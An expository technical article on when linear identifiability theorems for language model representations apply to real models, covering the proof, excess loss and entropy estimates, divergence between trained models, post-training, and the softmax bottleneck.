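# Identifiability theorems and real language models: what holds when prediction is imperfect

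## What the identifiability theorems prove and assume

A statistical model is identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that anyone who knew the distribution exactly could work out the parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. Since about 2016, theorists have therefore studied a weaker property, which is whether the data determine a network's representations (the vectors into which it turns its inputs) rather than its individual weights.

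According to one identifiability theorem, if two language models of the usual kind give the same probability to every possible next word in every possible text, then the vectors in their last layers differ by one linear transformation and nothing else that matters to prediction. This is useful to researchers who study the insides of language models, because a linear pattern found in one model's vectors would also be present in any model with the same predictions. But separately trained models almost never have exactly the same predictions. How much of the conclusion holds for models that agree only roughly depends on what the theorem assumes and where its proof uses each assumption.

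### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The model takes the text so far, called the context x, and assigns a probability to each token y that could come next. This is called next-token prediction. The model writes by repeating this step, adding one token each time.

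The computation has two parts. A large neural network, nowadays a transformer, turns the context into a vector of M numbers in its last layer. This vector is the embedding, f(x). Separately, the model stores one vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary, the unembedding g(y). To score a token, the model takes the dot product f(x)·g(y), that is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is the token's logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

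p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′.

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and several image models all fit this formula, so a single theorem can cover them.

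A softmax's output depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Equivalently, the log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), with no Z(x) term. The proof below depends on this.

Training adjusts the network so that the tokens that actually came next in the training text receive high probability. At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and the average of these losses is the cross-entropy. It does not fall to zero even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable: after most contexts several continuations are possible. The lowest value that any predictor can reach is the entropy of the text source. What a model loses above that floor is its excess loss, and the excess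 loss equals the average, over contexts, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the model:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

Suppose that after some context the source continues with one of three tokens, with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The entropy there is about 1.011 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives each token 1/3 has a cross-entropy of about 1.099, so its excess loss at this context, which equals the KL divergence, is about 0.087. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. It weights each token by its probability under the source, so a token the source almost never produces adds little to the divergence, even if the model's probability for it is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

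### The linear identifiability theorem

For any given model, infinitely many others make the same predictions. Multiplying all embeddings by an invertible M × M matrix and all unembeddings by the inverse of its transpose leaves every dot product, and therefore every logit, unchanged. Adding the same vector to every unembedding also preserves the predictions, because it shifts all the logits of a context equally. The theorem states that, under one condition, two models with the same predictions can differ only by these two kinds of change.

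The condition is diversity: the embeddings, and also the differences between unembeddings, must span the whole M-dimensional space, which means that no direction in the space goes unused. Now let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two models with vectors of the same length M, and let the first satisfy the diversity condition. Fix one token y₀ as a pivot and write g₀(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y₀), and likewise g₀′(y). If p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every context and every token, then there is an invertible matrix A such that

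f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y)

for every x and y, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. Two models that stand in this relation are linearly equivalent. The implication also holds in the other direction, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state it: linearly equivalent models have equal distributions.

Roeder and colleagues assume that both models have diverse unembeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, assume diversity for only one model, but in both its embeddings and its unembeddings. The proof roughly follows theirs.

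Start from the equality of the two probabilities and take logarithms. For every context and token,

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x).

The normalising terms are a nuisance, because they can differ between the models. They do not depend on the token, though, so subtracting the same equation for the pivot token y₀ removes them:

f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y).

This is one equation about M unknown coordinates of f(x), and one is not enough to pin them down. Diversity supplies the rest. It guarantees M tokens whose difference vectors g₀(y₁), …, g₀(y_M) are linearly independent. Let these be the columns of a matrix L, and let the second model's difference vectors for the same tokens be the columns of L′. The M equations then stack into

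Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

L is square and its columns are independent, so it has an inverse, and f(x) = A f′(x), where A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ. A depends only on the unembeddings, not on the context x, so the same matrix relates the two models' embeddings for every context.

Let the columns of N be the first model's embeddings of M contexts, chosen to be linearly independent, and let the columns of N′ be the second model's embeddings of the same contexts. Then N = A N′. N has rank M, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, so A and N′ also have rank M, and A is therefore invertible. For the unembeddings, substituting f(x) = A f′(x) into the pivot equation gives f′(x)·(Aᵀ g₀(y) − g₀′(y)) = 0 for every context x. The vectors f′(x) span the space, so Aᵀ g₀(y) = g₀′(y), and hence g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y).

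In the same year, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) proved a related theorem in *ICE-BeeM* for models that assign a density to a continuous variable, such as an image, given a second variable, such as a label. These models also use a dot product of two learned vectors. The theorem likewise requires M + 1 values of one variable whose difference vectors form an invertible matrix, and it shows that the image features are unique up to a matrix and an added constant vector. (The constant corresponds to the vector that one can add to all unembeddings of a language model.) The proof also requires the feature extractor to have a full-rank matrix of partial derivatives, a condition that has no meaning for discrete tokens and that Roeder and colleagues do not need. Khemakhem and colleagues also proved a stronger result for features that are non-negative and fill the whole non-negative region.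 Such features are unique up to reordering and rescaling, because a rotation would make some of them negative. Ordinary language models do not restrict their features in this way, so their features are still determined only up to an unknown matrix.

### An example with three tokens

Let M be 2 and let the vocabulary be "tea", "milk" and "coffee". Three tokens is the minimum here, because M difference vectors require M + 1 tokens. The first model embeds the context "She drank the" as (ln 2, ln 3), about (0.693, 1.099), and the second model embeds it as (ln 2 − ln 3, ln 3), about (−0.405, 1.099).

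| Token | First model: unembedding | Logit | Second model: unembedding | Logit | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | −0.405 | 1/6 |
| milk | (1, 0) | 0.693 | (2, 1) | 0.288 | 2/6 |
| coffee | (0, 1) | 1.099 | (1, 1) | 0.693 | 3/6 |

The exponentials of the first model's logits are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The second model's are 2/3, 4/3 and 2, which add up to 4. Dividing each exponential by its model's sum gives the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for both models.

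With "tea" as the pivot, the first model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so L is the identity matrix. The second model's are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The formula for A gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds the second coordinate to the first and leaves the second unchanged. It maps (−0.405, 1.099) to (0.693, 1.099), as expected.

A single context proves little, because some invertible matrix maps any non-zero vector to any other, so A needs to be tested on a second context. Suppose both models give "tea" a probability of 2/3 after "In the teapot there was", and the other two tokens 1/6 each. Given their unembeddings, the first model can produce these probabilities only with the embedding (−1.386, −1.386), and the second only with (0, −1.386). The same matrix A maps the second of these vectors to the first.

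The example also shows why the theorem is about differences between unembeddings. The vector for "tea" is (1, 0) in the second model and (0, 0) in the first, and no invertible matrix maps a non-zero vector to zero. An invertible matrix can still map the differences in one model to those in the other.

The two models differ in some things that researchers like to measure. The difference vectors for "milk" and "coffee" meet at a right angle in the first model and at 45 degrees in the second, although the predictions are identical. The predictions alone therefore don't determine angles, distances or individual coordinates. They do determine linear separability. If a vector w has a positive dot product with the first model's embeddings of French texts and a negative one with all others, then Aᵀw separates the second model's embeddings in the same way. Khemakhem and colleagues made a similar practical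 distinction: a linear ambiguity may do no harm to a classifier trained on the representations, but a method of causal discovery that tests individual latent variables for independence would not work at all.

### Agreement between models and truth about the world

The theorem's premises and conclusion concern only two models and their probabilities, not the world that the text describes. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability that much of the earlier literature blurs. Both definitions consider all the parameter settings that reach the lowest possible expected loss. The model is statistically identifiable, up to some class of transformations such as the invertible linear ones, if the representations of any two of these settings match after a transformation from the class. It is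 structurally identifiable if the representations of every such setting match the latent variables that generated the data, again after a transformation from the class. In their summary, statistical identifiability makes representations consistent and structural identifiability makes them consistently "correct". Both definitions include a tolerance ε, the largest gap that may remain after the transformation, and ε = 0 is the exact case.

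The statistical idea is the textbook definition from mathematical statistics. The structural one goes back to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure in a model could have produced a given distribution of observations. Their question assumes that the model contains the true structure.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the gap with linear regression. As a numerical example, suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and many analysts each fit a straight line by least squares to unlimited data. They will all get the line y = x − 1/6. The slope and intercept are identifiable in the statistical sense, but the true relation is a curve, and at x = 0 the line predicts −1/6 when the correct value is 0. The analysts agree because they used the same method on the same data, and they would agree just as closely if a straight line described the relation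 very badly.

If two language models agree because both were fitted to the same corpus with the same objective, their agreement is evidence about the corpus and the objective. A falsehood or prejudice that runs through the text would shape both models' vectors, and the vectors would still match up to a linear transformation. Roeder and colleagues saw this as a risk of their own theorem, since models may learn biased representations that are fixed for a given dataset and task, and the mathematics can then make those representations look falsely objective. Inferring truth from agreement requires a further premise about how the world produces text, and each of the theorems about latent concepts supplies one.

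Asking only for consistency has the advantage that the model family need not contain the true distribution. Nelson and colleagues argue that for GPT-type models a unique best approximation is enough, just as a regression line is unique even when no line is correct. This is true, but uniqueness is a substantial assumption. Their condition takes the unembeddings as given and requires a single best embedding for each context, whereas a language model learns its unembeddings too. For example, three contexts might each favour a different one of three tokens, all equally strongly, while the model's vectors have only one dimension, which is too few to represent the pattern. Relabelling the contexts and tokens then turns any lowest-loss solution into another with the same loss, and some of these solutions are not linearly equivalent. Real text is much less symmetrical, and exact ties may be rare.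 Still, perfect training alone does not guarantee that two models too small to match their source will make the same predictions.

### The idealisations

The theorem is an implication from exact premises, so nothing follows from it, not even a weaker version of its conclusion, about models that meet the premises only approximately. The premises, together with the extra one that structural claims need, are these:

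1. The two models have equal distributions on every context. The proof uses equality of the log-probabilities themselves, for rare tokens as much as for common ones. Nielsen and colleagues remark in the 2026 paper that independently trained models will almost never satisfy this exactly, even on the same data.

2. Training reaches a global optimum on unlimited data. This is the usual reason to expect equal distributions in the first place. As Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, explain, two models that both maximise the expected log-likelihood, and that can both represent the source, must equal the source and hence each other. They add two reasons for doubt about the capacity. A fixed M limits which distributions a model can express, and a softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, while some strings surely never occur in real text. Where the true probability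 is zero there is not even an optimum to reach, since the loss can always fall a little further as the vectors grow.

3. At least one of the models satisfies the diversity condition. A vocabulary of more than M tokens is necessary for this and does not guarantee it.

4. The representations have equal dimension, and the models share a vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues lift the requirement of equal dimension, along with diversity, but their conclusion then covers only those components of the vectors that affect the logits.

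5. Only the last layer counts. The proof needs vectors that enter the logits through a dot product. Below that layer the two networks may differ in depth and architecture, and the theorem places no constraint on what happens there. Nelson and colleagues do prove an approximate result for earlier layers, on the added condition that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.

6. For structural claims, the text comes from a true generating process of the assumed form. The latent variables must exist, and they must give rise to the text in the way that the particular theorem specifies. The linear identifiability theorem does without this premise, and for the same reason it cannot show that a representation is correct.

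## How close trained models come to optimal next-token prediction

Two models that both predicted text perfectly would meet the theorem's premise of equal distributions. A real model's excess loss, which is its cross-entropy minus the entropy of the text, measures how far it is from perfect prediction. Anyone with the model and some fresh text can measure the cross-entropy, but the excess loss is hard to measure because the entropy is unknown.

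### The loss and its floor

Let p be the source's distribution over next tokens after a context x, and q the model's. The expected loss after x is the average of −log q(y) over the tokens that the source might produce. Since −log q(y) equals −log p(y) plus log( p(y)/q(y) ), the average splits into two sums:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source after x, and the second is the KL divergence from the source to the model. Averaging both over contexts gives loss = source entropy + excess loss, the identity that *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) starts from.

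The excess loss is never negative, so a model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy, but it gives no lower bound. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The entropy may be 1.9, in which case the model is nearly optimal, or it may be 1.5. A better model with a loss of 1.8 would rule out 1.9 but not 1.5.

The entropy also depends on how much of the text a predictor can see. In the middle of the last century, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage and concluded that the entropy per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the experiment with four open language models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On ordinary web pages, the loss was still falling at the longest contexts. Three of the four models had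 almost the same loss beyond 1,000 characters. This could mean that they had all reached the lowest possible loss, or that they shared the same errors because their designs and training data were similar.

Genre also matters. For one of the models, poems were much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and the loss on poems did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects the poems themselves or how much poetry the model had seen in training. Either way, "the entropy of English" means the entropy of a particular corpus.

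Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A loss of 0.4 nats per character is 1.6 nats per token if tokens average four characters, and 2.0 if they average five. Losses per token are therefore comparable only between models with the same tokenizer, so careful comparisons use loss per character or byte. Given these difficulties, it's not surprising that Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, call accurate entropy estimates from ordinary next-token models computationally infeasible at present.

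### Estimating the floor from scaling laws

The usual way around the problem is to extrapolate. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink to zero as N and D grow, and E is what remains. If unlimited size and data would lead to perfect prediction, E is the entropy and the other two terms add up to the excess loss. This is an assumption about the training recipe. A recipe that levels off above the entropy, perhaps because its context window is too short, has that permanent error hidden inside its E.

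Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known fit in 2022, based on more than 400 training runs, and used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got a different answer. The original optimiser had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed, and the published exponents had also lost accuracy in rounding. Putting Chinchilla's size and data into each version of the formula gives these values, in nats per token:

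| Fit | Floor E | Term for model size | Term for data | Excess loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 |

The excess loss is about 0.25 nats by the published fit and 0.16 by the refit. An excess of 0.25 means that the model gives the true next token a probability about 22 percent lower, in geometric mean, than the source does. At 0.16, it is about 15 percent lower. The two fits' floors differ by roughly 0.12 nats, nearly as much as the refit's entire excess loss, whereas their predicted losses differ by only about 0.04. The data therefore determine the total loss much better than they determine how it divides into floor and excess.

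These fits are now dated, but newer work has, if anything, made the floor look less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs and then searched for other parameter values that fitted each set at least as well. Among the most extreme of these, predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss at larger scales differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread reflects poor optimisation, because the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 percent. But better optimisation would not remove all of it. On an artificial dataset, two fits that were both provably within 1 percent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

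Much of the difficulty comes from E, which the training runs constrain only weakly because the other four numbers in the formula can shift to compensate for a wrong value, as *Skaling* (2026) explains. *Skaling* instead fits the differences between the losses of pairs of runs, in which E cancels. This reduced the error of the formula's long-range predictions from 2.46 to 0.79 percent on one collection of runs and from 5.17 to 3.67 percent on another. However, the differences contain no information about E, so they cannot give the excess loss. The original formula's forecasts also get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). That gap is widest for E, which is a forecast for infinite size and data.

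The most recent floor estimate comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured 77 public models and 98 small character-level ones on web pages from August 2026, chosen because few of the models would have seen them in training. Their central value is 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. At 4.8 bytes per token, about the average for one current tokenizer on English web text, that range is 0.35 nats per token wide, which is more than either estimate of Chinchilla's whole excess loss. A large model's excess loss is probably some tenths of a nat per token, but the second decimal place would depend on the choice of fit.

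### Why a small average is not equality on every context

Even an exact value for the excess loss would only be an average, and the theorem needs equality after every context. An average of 0.16 nats is what a model would have if it matched the source perfectly after 84 contexts in 100 and had a divergence of 1 nat after each of the other 16. A context with a probability of one in a million could have a divergence of 100 nats and add only 0.0001 to the average. Contexts that never occur in the source, such as a strange prompt that a researcher makes up to probe a model, add nothing at all. (Small divergences after every context would still not be enough to fix the representations, but that is a separate problem.)

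A more basic difficulty is that most long contexts occur only once. As a rough calculation, if text has an entropy of about 1.8 nats per token, a stretch of 20 tokens has at least 36 nats, so a typical stretch has a probability of around e⁻³⁶, or one in 4 × 10¹⁵. A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens has 1.4 × 10¹² places where that stretch could start, so the expected number of further copies is about 0.0003. Quotations, licences and copied web pages do recur, but an ordinary 20-token context does not, and current models use contexts of many thousands of tokens.

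So the corpus never shows the distribution that the model is supposed to match. Suppose that a long passage ending in "she drank the" occurs once, followed by "coffee", and that the source's true probabilities for the next word are 1/6 for "tea", 2/6 for "milk" and 3/6 for "coffee". The corpus contains only one token drawn from this distribution, and the best fit to that token alone would give "coffee" a probability of 1 instead of 3/6. A model can get close to the right probabilities only by generalising from similar passages, and what counts as similar depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two models can generalise differently here and still have the same average loss.

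Fresh test text doesn't help with single contexts either, because it supplies only one next token for each. Researchers can measure the average loss accurately, since random variation between tokens averages out over millions of positions, but they cannot measure the divergence from the source after any particular context. To estimate that divergence, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to substitute a separate trained model for the source (a 30-billion-parameter model for the Pythia family, for example), and the size of their estimates depended on which model they chose.

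Researchers can check a model's calibration. For example, they collect all the cases in which the model gave some token a probability of 70 percent and count whether that token appeared in about 70 percent of them. Large pretrained models do well on this test. Correcting the remaining miscalibration improved the loss of 45 public checkpoints by less than 0.34 percent. But a model that always gave each token its overall frequency in the language, regardless of context, would also be perfectly calibrated, so a well-calibrated model can still make large errors after individual contexts.

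### How far trained models are from each other

It's much easier to compare two trained models with each other than with the source, because a researcher can read both models' distributions in full. This is also the comparison in the theorem's premise.

In the preprint *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared ten pairs of models with the same tokenizer on 200 natural contexts. For each context, he took the square roots of the probabilities in each model's next-token distribution and measured the straight-line distance between the two resulting vectors. This root-probability distance is 0 for equal distributions and √2, about 1.41, for distributions with no token in common. The median over contexts was between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the pair.

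Suppose one model gives two tokens a probability of 50 percent each after some context. At a distance of 0.34, another model would split them about 82 to 18, and at 0.71 it would give one of them more than 99 percent. The median distance was 0.34 between a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters, from the Pythia family of open models, and Mamba, a model of the same size with a different architecture. It was 0.71 between the largest Pythia model that Picozzi compared, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the smallest, with 70 million. As the smaller model in the comparison grew to 1.4 billion parameters, the median distance fell to 0.35, and the median KL divergence (made symmetric between the models) fell from 1.07 to 0.23 nats. Larger models are more alike, but at half of the contexts their predictions still differ by more than the 82-to-18 example. Contexts that led to similar predictions in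 one model largely did so in the others too, which is a weaker property than equal distributions.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared many more models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, using a method that needs less computation. They recorded the log-probability each model gave to each of 10,000 texts, and estimated the KL divergence between two models from how much the difference between their log-probabilities varied from text to text. The median divergence was 0.12 bits per byte between training runs of one Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, 0.48 between Pythia models of different sizes, and 2.2 between models picked at random. For comparison, the lowest loss of any model on the same texts was about 0.71 bits per byte, which is an upper bound on the texts' entropy.

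Kishino and colleagues' method is accurate only for models that are already close to each other, and its larger figures are probably too high. It gives 1.7 bits per byte for the Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Picozzi reports 1.07 nats per token, or about 0.3 bits per byte, for a pair even further apart in size. The two studies used different texts, and Picozzi gives a median while Kishino and colleagues estimate an average, but these differences hardly explain a fivefold gap. Kishino and colleagues' ranking is more trustworthy than their values. They find that changing the seed alters a model's predictions less than changing its size, which in turn alters them less than switching to a different model family.

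Separate training runs can become less alike even as their losses fall. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) followed five runs of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and measured the KL divergence between the runs throughout training. At the start, all runs predict nearly uniform distributions, so they agree closely but predict badly. In the first few hundred steps they learn how frequent each token is and become more alike. Then they begin to use the context, each in its own way, and the divergence between them rises sharply even though every run is getting closer to the source. After about 2,000 steps, runs of the larger models slowly become more alike again, while runs of the smallest models end up about as far apart as they began.

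The averages don't show how much agreement between runs varied by token. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before any training. Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 positions of English text and models that are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other text or larger models. But the pattern fits the problem of contexts that occur only once. Where the corpus gives little direct evidence, the prediction depends on how each run happens to generalise.

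Disagreement between models also gives a lower bound on their distance from the true distribution, and computing it doesn't require knowing the entropy. If two models are 0.34 apart after some context, at least one of them must be 0.17 or more from the true distribution. Picozzi proves that the squared distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so that model's divergence there is at least 0.17², or about 0.03 nats. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues improve on this argument by averaging the log-probabilities of several models and rescaling the result into a proper distribution. The combined model's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. It also can't fall below the entropy, so the members' average excess loss is at least as large as the improvement from combining them. The combined model's remaining error includes mistakes that all the members share, which comparing them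 can't reveal.

The improvement, called the spread, is zero only if all the members agree. It shrinks slowly with model size. In the families of public models, it falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.118 and 0.200, so halving it takes a model somewhere between 30 and 350 times as large. If the central estimate of the floor is right, excess loss falls faster, and halving it takes a model only about 9 to 38 times as large. In the character-level models, training on more data did little to reduce the spread after an early phase.

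If these trends continue, bigger models will get closer to the equality that the theorem assumes but never reach it, and their progress will be slower than you would expect from their falling losses.

### What post-training changes

Everything so far concerns models trained only on next-token prediction. The models people talk to have had further training designed to move them away from the text distribution.

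Instruction tuning continues with the same kind of loss on a different source, a collection of requests paired with good answers. A tuned model that reached the optimum would match the distribution of answers in that collection, not the distribution of text on the web. Reinforcement learning drops the idea of matching a source. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers often add a penalty, with some weight β, on the KL divergence from the model they started with. The best possible distribution under such a penalty has a simple form:

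p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where r is the reward for answer y and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the three drinks again, treat each as a complete answer, and let the reward be 1 for "tea" and 0 for the others, with β = 0.5. The weight of "tea" grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the probabilities change from 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 to about 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24. The KL divergence from the text distribution to the new one is 0.39 nats, more than Chinchilla's average excess loss by either fit. In this example training has succeeded completely, and the new distribution is wrong as a prediction of text because the reward asks for something else.

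There are still few measurements on real models. Kishino and colleagues compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte, more than three times the median between random seeds. The mean was 1.5, because some models moved much further than others. These figures share the weakness of the rest of their scale, and they don't separate instruction tuning from reinforcement learning or other kinds of fine-tuning. They also describe predictions on ordinary documents, and a chat model may well have changed more in conversations, where most of its new training took place. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, studied output instead and found that the words language models produce have lower entropy than written or spoken American English. Prompts and sampling settings also affect output, so post-training may not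 be the whole cause.

The linear identifiability theorem still holds for chat models, because it assumes nothing about text. But chat models lack the usual reason for expecting two models to have equal distributions, which is a shared source that both were trained to match. Two companies' chat models are trained with different example answers and different rewards, so they would differ even if both training runs were perfect. If both runs used the same reward and the same penalty for moving away from a shared starting model, the optimal distribution would be unique. Without a penalty, it usually isn't. For example, if two answers tie for the highest reward, a model that splits them 50 to 50 and one that splits them 90 to 10 earn the same reward.

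Post-training is a bigger problem for theorems about the latent variables behind text, because a chat model's probabilities reflect what its developers rewarded as well as the process that generated the text. As stated, these theorems could apply at most to the base model. The chat model may have kept most of the base model's structure, but that would have to be shown empirically, because none of these theorems imply it.

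## Whether tokens and contexts are diverse enough

The linear identifiability theorem needs its diversity condition even when two models make exactly the same predictions. If the differences between unembeddings do not span the embedding space, the matrix L in the proof has no inverse, and equal logits no longer determine the embeddings. Strictly speaking, this is the easiest premise to satisfy, but a model can satisfy it and still leave many directions of its embeddings almost undetermined.

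### What the condition requires

GPT-2's vectors have about a thousand dimensions, so, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, its vocabulary easily supplies the M + 1 tokens that the condition needs. Having enough tokens isn't sufficient, because 50,000 vectors could all lie in one plane. But training starts from random vectors, and vectors drawn from a continuous distribution share a lower-dimensional subspace with probability zero. Training would have to move every one of them exactly into such a subspace. The context embeddings must also span M dimensions, and there are far more possible contexts than dimensions.

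One common design breaks a strict version of the diversity condition, though harmlessly. The Pythia models end with a step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, so that they add up to zero. The resulting vectors span only M − 1 dimensions, and *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) removes the missing direction before analysing these models. LayerNorm then adds a learned constant vector, which can make the embeddings span all M dimensions. But Nielsen and colleagues define diversity using differences between embeddings, where the constant cancels because it is the same in every context, so the condition still fails. The theorem's argument still works for the other M − 1 dimensions.

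### A full-rank matrix can still be badly conditioned

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Singular values of 0.01 and 100 therefore count equally towards the rank, but the difference between them matters a great deal when the two models' logits are only roughly equal.

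Suppose that after some context the pivoted logits of the M tokens in the proof differ between the models by a vector of errors e(x). The equation in the proof becomes

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x) + e(x), and therefore f(x) = A f′(x) + L⁻ᵀ e(x).

Inverting a matrix replaces its singular values with their reciprocals, so if the smallest singular value of L is 0.01, the inverse makes an error in the worst direction 100 times as large. Nielsen and colleagues prove a general relation between any two diverse models, and its error term contains the same inverse.

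In an example that again uses the tokens "tea", "milk" and "coffee", both models have two dimensions and the same unembeddings, so A is the identity matrix. With "tea" as the pivot, L is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01, which are its singular values. (The value 0.01 is for easy arithmetic and does not come from a real model.) The first model embeds a context as (0.693, 1). The second model's logit for "coffee" is 0.1 higher.

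| Token | Unembedding in both models | First model: logit | Probability | Second model: logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.249 | 0 | 0.243 |
| milk | (1, 0) | 0.693 | 0.499 | 0.693 | 0.486 |
| coffee | (0, 0.01) | 0.010 | 0.252 | 0.110 | 0.271 |

Only the second coordinate affects the logit of "coffee", and the unembedding multiplies it by 0.01. To raise the logit by 0.1, the coordinate must rise by 0.1/0.01 = 10, whereas the same error in the logit of "milk" would move the first coordinate by only 0.1. The first model's embedding is (0.693, 1), so the second model's is (0.693, 11). Yet the two models' predictions are nearly identical, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats. Their root-probability distance is about 0.02, while the medians for the pairs of real models in Picozzi's comparison were between 0.30 and 0.71.

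An error of 10 may be large or small, depending on how much the second coordinate normally varies. Suppose its standard deviation across contexts is 1, and the logit errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to it. The correlation between the two models' second coordinates is then only about 0.1. If the coordinate's standard deviation is 1,000 instead, the correlation is above 0.999.

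Dividing the second coordinate of every embedding by 100 and multiplying that of every unembedding by 100 would turn L into the identity matrix without changing any prediction, so the singular values of the unembeddings are not enough to judge conditioning. Such rescaling can't change how much the logits vary along each direction. If two models' logits differ by more than this variation, the direction is undetermined in practice, whatever the rank.

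### How many directions real models use

The logits form a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token. Each entry is a dot product of vectors of length M, so the matrix has rank at most M, however many contexts and tokens it covers. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts log Z(x) from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by one, so the limit becomes M + 1, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows. If the true log-probabilities of text form a matrix of higher rank, no model with M dimensions can match them. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. It also applies to an infinite set of contexts, because a finite subset is enough to create it, as *MultiHashFormer* (2026) notes.

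Let r be the rank of the source's matrix of log-ratios log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). The bottleneck prevents a model from matching the source if M is less than r. When M is greater than r, the model can match the source, but only if some dimensions have no effect on the logits. Such a model isn't diverse, because a diverse model's logit matrix has rank M. So a model can be both perfect and diverse only if M equals r, which model designers don't know.

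Yang and colleagues, who described the bottleneck in 2018, suspected that natural language has a high rank and looked for output layers without the limit. In 2024 Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot used the same idea to study why small language models underperform and saturate. More recent evidence suggests that rank is not the main obstacle. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 strings from the Pythia models' training corpus, counted which tokens followed each one, and fitted a logit matrix to the results. The matrix had rank 2,560, the dimension of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. It came much closer to the counts than any of the trained models, including one with 12 billion parameters, although the fit could use any vectors, whereas a real network has to compute its embeddings from the text.

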